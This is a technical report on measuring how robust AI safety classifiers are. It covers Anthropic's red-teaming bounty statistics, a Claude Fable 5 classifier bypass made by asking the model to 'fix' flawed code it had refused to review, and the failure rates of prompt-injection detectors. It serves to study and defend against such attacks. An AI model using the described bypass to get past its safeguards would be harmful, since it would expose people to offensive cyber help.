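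## Constitutional Classifiers: measuring robustness by red-teaming

Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These classifiers are far too large for current verifiers, so Anthropic estimates their robustness by paying people to attack them. For four versions of the system, it has published how many serious failures the attackers found and how many queries they sent.

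### Training on examples written from rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that name permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tune language models on the results and on harmless conversations.

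The constitution can't serve as the specification in a proof, and training a classifier on examples written from it doesn't guarantee that the classifier follows its rules.

The prototype had two classifiers. One scored the user's prompt. The other scored the reply after every token, predicting from the text so far whether the complete reply would be harmful. The system stopped the reply as soon as a score passed the threshold. The effective score of a reply is therefore the highest score that any of its beginnings receives:

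F(reply) = max f(first k tokens), over every k up to the length of the reply.

Adding text to the end of a reply can't lower this maximum, much as adding features can't lower a monotonic malware score. This property gives little protection, though, because an attacker wants a reply whose beginnings all score low.

The prototype was strict enough to refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, reports that a later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, that version reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

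### A probe that escalates to a larger classifier

A classifier that checks only the prompt or only the reply can miss some harmful exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the original pair. Their next version put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. This two-stage system used 28% as much compute as the original pair.

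The version of January 2026 uses a linear probe as its first stage. While Claude writes a reply, the probe takes activations that the model has already computed and forms a weighted sum at each token,

z = w·h + b,

where h joins together the activations from every layer. A running average smooths z, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then decides on the combined score

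z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The system used 3.5% as much compute as the old pair of classifiers.

The probe has the same form as the final layer that Kezins and colleagues verified, so their corner check would work on it. But as with that layer, the check would cover a box of activations without showing which prompts produce activations inside it.

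Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe and a larger classifier together on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teaming. The combination did better than either alone, apparently because the mistakes of the two overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for combining them on the same exchanges, which could inflate the result, although equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that the test used stored attacks, so it did not measure how well the combination resists attackers who adapt to it.

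### A threshold set by refusals

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the old pair and the exchange classifier so that the system refused 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. They calibrated the larger classifier in the two-stage system to the same rate. Sharma and colleagues had earlier tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives.

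Neither method limits the miss rate against new attacks, so the calibration gives the operator no warning if attackers find a style of request that lowers the scores of harmful exchanges.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on production traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been harmful, and if so, the false positive rate is slightly lower. The 87% compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. On production traffic, the researchers' own implementation of the old design refused 0.073%. The final system refuses less than that, but more than the two versions before it, the exchange classifier (0.038%)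 and the two-stage system (0.036%).

### Who attacks and what counts as success

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security testers. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. They counted 183 as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times.

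Red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues focus on such universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step. If a process has ten steps and the answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But a strategy that works on one question may well work on similar ones, and attackers can retry, so the 0.6% figure probably understates their chances.

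Language models grade the red-teamers' answers. One model lists the main points in an unguarded model's answers to each question, and this list serves as the rubric. Another model counts how many of those points appear in a red-teamer's answer. The answer passes if it contains at least half as many points as the unguarded answers do on average.

None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days, and one used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

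Cunningham and colleagues also use eight questions. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that passes on more than five of them. Their main measure of robustness is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries.

| Version | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
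| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

### What thirteen discoveries and two can settle

The intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the counts, assuming that discoveries arrive independently and at a constant average rate. The number of discoveries then has a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k discoveries is e^(−μ)μ^k/k! when the expected number is μ. The upper limit is the μ at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the μ at which the observed count or a higher one would.

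For the final system's single discovery, the upper limit solves e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 5.57. The lower limit solves 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.025. Dividing both limits by 198 thousand queries gives the interval in the last row.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is more robust than the old pair. Its measured rate is less than half as high, but its interval contains the old pair's entire interval. Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. The two campaigns produced 15 discoveries in 921,000 queries. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries and accounted for two of the discoveries. If both systems had the same rate, each discovery would have a 24.5% chance of coming from the exchange campaign, and two or fewer would come from it about 25% of the time. The result is therefore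 quite compatible with no improvement.

The same calculation for the final system gives 15%. Pooling the three newer versions gives eight discoveries in 993,000 queries, and a split at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it doesn't show which is best. Anthropic would need about two million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving from the old rate.

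### Queries from people who learn

These calculations treat every query as an independent trial, but red-teamers learn from earlier attempts and can repeat what works. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted each attempt based on the previous response.

Discoveries can also be related, since a person who finds one weakness may report several variations on it. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the old pair came from only five separate ideas, the uncertainty would be that of a count of five, whose upper limit is about seven times its lower limit. For 13 independent discoveries, the ratio is about three.

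The rate also depends on how quickly red-teamers send queries. Suppose two red-teamers each need 30 hours to find a vulnerability, but one sends ten queries an hour by hand and the other sends a thousand an hour with a script. The first has a rate of 3.3 discoveries per thousand queries and the second 0.033. Against the final system, red-teamers averaged 114 queries an hour, which suggests that some used scripts or sent queries in batches.

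The measured rate also depends on which queries are counted. Cunningham and colleagues include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other work. This could also exclude a skilled attacker whom the classifier rarely stopped. In the February 2025 demonstration, Anthropic counted only the 339 people who had passed at least one question. They held about 300,000 chats, and four of them passed every level, a rate of 0.013 per thousand chats. Counting all 13,960 users, who held more than 800,000 chats, would lower the rate to 0.005 per thousand.

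### Estimating hours

Hours are closer to what an attacker spends, but they are harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues divided time into slots of equal length and counted those in which a person had sent at least one query. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants in a survey. The estimate for the prototype was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. (Their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours corresponds to the lower end.)

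Constitutional Classifiers calculates that interval by resampling the survey answers many times and recalculating the total each time. In a check on participants whose answers were held back, the middle 90% of the recalculated totals was too narrow, and it took the middle 99.9% to include the reported total 90% of the time. Participants may also have overstated their hours.

Cunningham and colleagues measure red-teaming time by counting the five-minute slots that contain a query. A script that sends queries all night adds the whole night to the total, while someone who thinks for an hour between two queries adds ten minutes.

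Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. The two figures measure different things, since the total includes the time of everyone who found nothing. With one discovery in 1,736 hours, the 95% Poisson interval for the discovery rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

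The 30 hours is also the longest minimum discovery time among the four systems. A minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises, even if the systems are equally strong. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query because, as they acknowledge, discovery times depend more heavily on the volume of red-teaming.

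Mean discovery times also leave out the hours of people who tried and failed, which makes the figures harder to compare. The four attacks that passed on all eight questions against the old pair took 27 hours on average, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. For the two-stage system, the mean over all high-risk vulnerabilities was 33 hours.

### How the grader moves the count

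With so few discoveries, a single grading error can change the result. Finding a second vulnerability in the final system would have doubled its rate and put it above the exchange classifier's.

Suppose the grader has a 5% chance of misjudging each answer, independently of the others. An attack that truly passes on six of the eight questions would then fall short of the definition about 24% of the time, and one that truly passes on five would meet it about 11% of the time.

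Real graders can make systematic errors. Sharma and colleagues examined the highest-scoring reports against the prototype and concluded that red-teamers had mostly exploited the rubric. Many answers contained enough of the expected points to score well without giving usable instructions. They considered the evaluation the weakest part of the system. If they are right, the grader counted too many successes, although they warn that it may also have missed harmful answers.

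The results also depend on the pass mark. When the researchers required half the detail of an unguarded answer, nine reports against the prototype passed on more than six of the ten questions. When they required similar detail, no report passed on more than five. The choice of questions also has a large effect, since four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 passed on the easiest.

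In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had been run again. Rerunning a grader is less likely to reveal mistakes that it makes every time.

In the automated *red-team study*, three judge models voted again on every apparent success. If each judge had an independent 5% chance of error, the majority would be wrong 0.7% of the time, but language models probably share some errors. Because the panel reviewed only apparent successes, it could lower the measured attack success rate by removing false ones but couldn't raise it by recovering harmful answers that the first grader had missed.

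One report against the prototype at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. They left the report out of their results because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable for measuring the classifier, but a test of the whole system as a security boundary should count the bug as a breach, because an attacker would still have received the text.

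### What a bounty buys

The maximum reward for the prototype was $15,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a maximum of $25,000 for a programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this later rose to $35,000. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for the prototype, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. At that rate, an expert with better-paid work has little financial reason to continue, but someone who wants a weapon might continue anyway. When red-teamers find nothing, the result therefore partly reflects how much effort the reward attracted.

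Cunningham and colleagues changed the red-teaming conditions before testing the two-stage system. They gave participants sample questions with rubrics, which improved submissions and so may have raised the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found. They also replaced four of the eight questions and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. An attack that succeeds on six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability but isn't universal, so the new rewards may have discouraged participants from reporting some of the attacks that the rate should include. The net effect of these changes is unknown, so the nearly identical rates for the two-stage and exchange systems are poor evidence that the systems are equally robust.

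The programme continues with Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that elicits detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions and any jailbreaks they find, including ones that Anthropic has since fixed. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from regrading the answers or recounting the jailbreaks.

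### Experts outside the programme

Participants in the bounty on the two-stage system sent 569,000 queries without finding an attack that could answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. More queries of the same kind or a narrower statistical interval would not have corrected for the difference in skill.

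Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for red-teaming versions of the system. They don't report the results of those tests, so the rates in the table come only from Anthropic's bounty programme.

AISI publishes some of its own results without naming the systems. It measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer almost as accurately as one without safeguards. AISI had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

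That increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because it is based on only one attack on each system. If the times were single draws from exponential distributions, the 95% interval for the ratio of their means would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two attacks also involved different work. The experts had to develop a new attack for the second system, whereas the first attack used a publicly known weakness, so its 10 minutes excludes the time someone else spent discovering that weakness.

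AISI also finds large differences between providers and between kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Davies (2025), gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for a model's robustness can therefore mislead if its safeguards concentrate on one domain. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so work that once needed an expert's time may now need mostly computing power.

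### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to predict how often a model will fail across millions of queries. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Some queries have higher probabilities than others, even if no failure appears in the test. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, and extends the fitted line on a log-log plot to larger numbers of queries.

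For example, suppose 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.001. If the pattern continues, 1 in 10,000 will exceed 0.01 and 1 in 100,000 will exceed 0.1. A developer could then use a test of a few thousand queries to predict a failure that is likely to appear only after deployment.

This works better than counting failures when later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The paper studies changes in the number of queries but not in their distribution, and its forecasts depend on past queries being representative of future ones. That may be close to true for ordinary users, but an attacker looks for queries unlike those in the test, which invalidates the forecast just as it invalidates a conformal guarantee.

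The discovery rate is no easier to extrapolate. Multiplying 0.005 per thousand by a chatbot's daily traffic wouldn't predict the number of breaches, because most users aren't attacking it. The paper mentions another approach, searching deliberately for rare failures during testing. Red-teamers already do this, but the result depends on how well they search.

### Looking for a comparable unit of effort

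FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automatically assembled attacks against four models and estimated the cost of finding one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

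Using the same attacks and grading for every model removes several of the problems with comparing Anthropic's campaigns. But the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, and such bounds depend on how much testing was done. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance. By the rule of three, twice as many independent failures would double the estimated minimum cost without any change to the model. (FAR.AI also corrects for candidates that are too similar to count separately.)

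The dollar figure applies to an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's software. For some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The ISO/IEC concept of attack potential, which combines knowledge, skill and resources, would account for more of this difference, but there is no agreed way to convert an hour of expert work into novice hours or automated queries.

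One way to compare two systems directly is to time how long the same experts take to break each one. But an expert who has just spent seven hours on the first system can use what they learned there on the second. Assigning different experts to each system avoids this problem but requires many more people. If the times to break a system are exponentially distributed and everyone continues until they succeed, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the mean time requires about 33 experts per system.

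## Claude Fable 5: a threshold changed after a reported bypass

In June 2026, the US government restricted a commercial language model three days after its release because of one reported bypass of a guardrail classifier. Anthropic then retrained the classifier, and the government lifted the restrictions. The outcome depended on how much weight to give a single failure of a learned filter, which nobody had settled beforehand.

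### From release to suspension and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has no cyber safeguards and is open only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 is open to everyone. Its classifiers are like those in the previous section and cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

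Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the cyber classifier. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the bypass, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but produced patches when the researchers asked it to fix the code. It had to find the flaws to patch them, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws.

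*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the deadline was 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

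The two sides disagree about those hours. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

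On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. An operator creates such a margin by setting the score threshold t lower than it would if nobody tried to evade the classifier.

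In this invented example, an attacker finds a rewording that lowers every score by 0.2. The last two columns each give the decision before and after the rewording.

| Request | Score | Reworded score | t = 0.5 | t = 0.3 (with margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw | 0.35 | 0.15 | allow, allow | block, allow |
| Search code for unknown flaws | 0.60 | 0.40 | block, allow | block, block |
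| Build a working exploit | 0.90 | 0.70 | block, block | block, block |

At t = 0.5, the rewording gets the search for unknown flaws past the classifier. At t = 0.3, it gets only the fix for a known flaw through, which the operator was willing to allow anyway. However, the lower threshold also blocks people who ask for that fix plainly.

A margin doesn't help against a rewording that lowers scores by a large amount. A drop of 0.65 would get the exploit through at either threshold. Nobody has proven a limit on how far a rewording can lower these scores, so the width of the margin is a matter of judgement. Anthropic considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June minor, meaning that it got into the margin or slightly beyond but didn't reach the core harmful behaviour.

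### What the margin cost

According to Anthropic's launch post, the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some users were affected far more than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example.

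Independent testers couldn't always tell which model they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

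A false positive does less harm when the request falls back to Opus 4.8, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This makes a low threshold more acceptable than it would be if every block ended in a refusal.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting its rules and retraining it. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still blocks everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary under Anthropic's current rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but does not report a miss rate.

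### Over 99% of one technique

Anthropic says the classifier it trained in June blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company does not say how many cases it tested or how much they varied.

The figure measures detection of one known technique, after the classifier was trained against it. In biometric testing terms, it is a detection rate for a single species of artefact. A classifier could block every version of Amazon's request and still miss a new technique.

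Even with the known technique, an attacker who can retry has a better chance of getting through than the remaining 1%. Anthropic responds that what occasionally gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Moussouris had written that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but it acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase.

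It is unclear how much security the new classifier added. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. An attacker who submits the code from Amazon's report may therefore still get the same information, only from a different model.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

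### The testing before launch

Before the release, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the main tests behind that claim.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two jailbreaks, each for one task |
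| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | none |
| AISI | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions about attacks, then some multi-step attacks, but not reliably |
| Trajectory Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days adapting an earlier method | one Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

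By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak supports a discovery rate below about one per 330 hours, if discoveries are independent and arrive at a constant rate. That bound applies to people like the bounty participants, who couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Most of them also attacked a different model with a slightly different probe. By the same rule, the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself support a success rate below 0.15% per submission.

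AISI's experts got further in about two days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours, although AISI warned against using its times to compare safeguards. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which was no more than this evidence supported.

Testers tried to make the model complete assigned offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system, so getting it to repair code would probably not have counted as a success. Finding no universal jailbreaks also does not rule out many narrow ones.

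### Whether this bypass mattered

Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

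Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that fixing code and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Kahn describes an open letter in which about 100 professionals asked the government to rescind the controls. They called models of this class good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Government officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's researchers had documented it as a way to get information that could help a cyberattack, though Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. The capabilities that the classifier was meant to restrict lend the government's position some support. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus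 4.8. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the letter's phrase "not uniquely good", and they mean that a serious failure of the classifier would expose substantial cyber capabilities.

The comparison with weaker models also doesn't show what the same request would have produced on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws, and Anthropic's results suggest that those were easy to find. If Fable 5 would have patched the harder flaws too, the technique went well beyond the margin, but Anthropic was right to call the bypass minor if the classifier would have intervened. Anthropic's account of the redeployment doesn't report a test on such code.

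A list that Anthropic published after the model's return slightly complicates Anthropic's argument. The list classifies fixing known flaws as harmless and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but it includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that the classifiers are supposed to block. On that reading, the classifiers missed the exploit code in Amazon's report, though the miss matters little if eight other models could write it.

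### Grading the failures

Anthropic published the list with a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It is developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Four criteria determine a jailbreak's level, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

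| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools can do the same | significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | works on a single vulnerability | works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | needs skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | already public |

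Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0.

Severity can therefore change while the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak technique increases its severity by raising the discoverability score.

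The scale would not have settled the argument in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass gave no capability gain, so it rates CJS-0. If officials were right that it unlocked dangerous abilities, the gain was above zero, and the bypass would also score high on ease because it takes only a few ordinary words. The two sides would have disagreed about the first criterion, capability gain, and the test needed to resolve that disagreement would still have been missing.

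A scale like this makes sense when the operator expects the boundary to fail sometimes. Microsoft similarly rates the evasion of an AI model by what the attacker gains. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but object that developers grade their own failures and have an incentive to understate them. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. They praise Anthropic's new reporting channel for Fable 5, which is unpaid but requires no non-disclosure agreement, and point out that there is no equivalent channel for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

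### What rate should be enough

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September 2026. It chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block it, so harmless requests blocked on purpose may not count. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This differs from its June claim, because a universal jailbreak need not be critical, and the absence of critical jailbreaks does not rule out high-severity ones.

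The FIDO Alliance sets the acceptable attack rate for fingerprint sensors in advance and has laboratories test against it. Fable 5 had no comparable limit. Anthropic expected several days' resistance, while officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Testing cannot demonstrate an attack rate of zero. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

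If a regulator instead required fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 expert hours, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 hours of testing without a discovery. That would take ten experts seven and a half weeks at 40 hours a week each. Anthropic replaced its cyber classifier within 18 days of the suspension. Under a strict reading of the requirement, the count would restart with every new classifier, so a demanding test before release would conflict with quick repairs afterward. The right limit would also depend on the model, because a bypass of Fable 5 could expose more than a bypass of Opus 4.8.

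It is also unclear who should choose the number. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and it has promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the June letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because the legal authorities behind it were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent body grade jailbreaks. None of these proposals specifies a rate at which a model may be released or must be withdrawn.

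## Prompt injection: detectors that score text and designs that restrict actions

The harm from a jailbreak is in the text the model writes, so a filter has to judge text. A prompt injection usually causes harm through an action, such as a payment or an email that the user never wanted. Designers can therefore try to detect the malicious text or restrict what an agent may do with outside data, regardless of its content.

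### Detectors on datasets they have never seen

Researchers usually test an injection detector by pooling several public datasets, training on part of each and testing on the rest. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows that this method overstates how well detectors handle new material. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, pooled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a linear probe on a language model's activations, like the first stage of Anthropic's January 2026 system.

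With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the usual test gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The drop matters for an agent that reads email. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of messages from the Enron email archive when its training data included other messages from that archive, and 17.4% when the whole archive was left out. An operator who relied on the first test, which is the usual one, might block far more ordinary email than expected.

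To look for the cause, Fomin split the activations into features, each meant to stand for one concept, and compared each feature's weight w with its weight w₍₋ᵢ₎ after leaving out dataset i. The retention score is

r = min w₍₋ᵢ₎/w, over every dataset i.

If removing one dataset reduces a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, the ratio r is 0.03, so the feature's usefulness to the detector came almost entirely from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had an r below 0.5 and were counted as dataset-specific shortcuts. The share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

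Such shortcuts work in the usual test because 11 of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset reveals the label. But they don't explain the whole drop. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the gap.

Fomin also ran existing detectors on the same prompts. The next table covers indirect injections, which are hidden in data the agent reads. Fomin tested the probe only on datasets it was not trained on.

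| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe, t = 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's probe, t = 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |

The abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* describes the first three rows as a failure, with 7–37% detection. LlamaGuard was trained to catch openly harmful requests and caught 97.4% of them, so its result here reflects the choice of tool more than the tool's quality. The judge's result depends heavily on how the tester words the question. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but with the wording that reached 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

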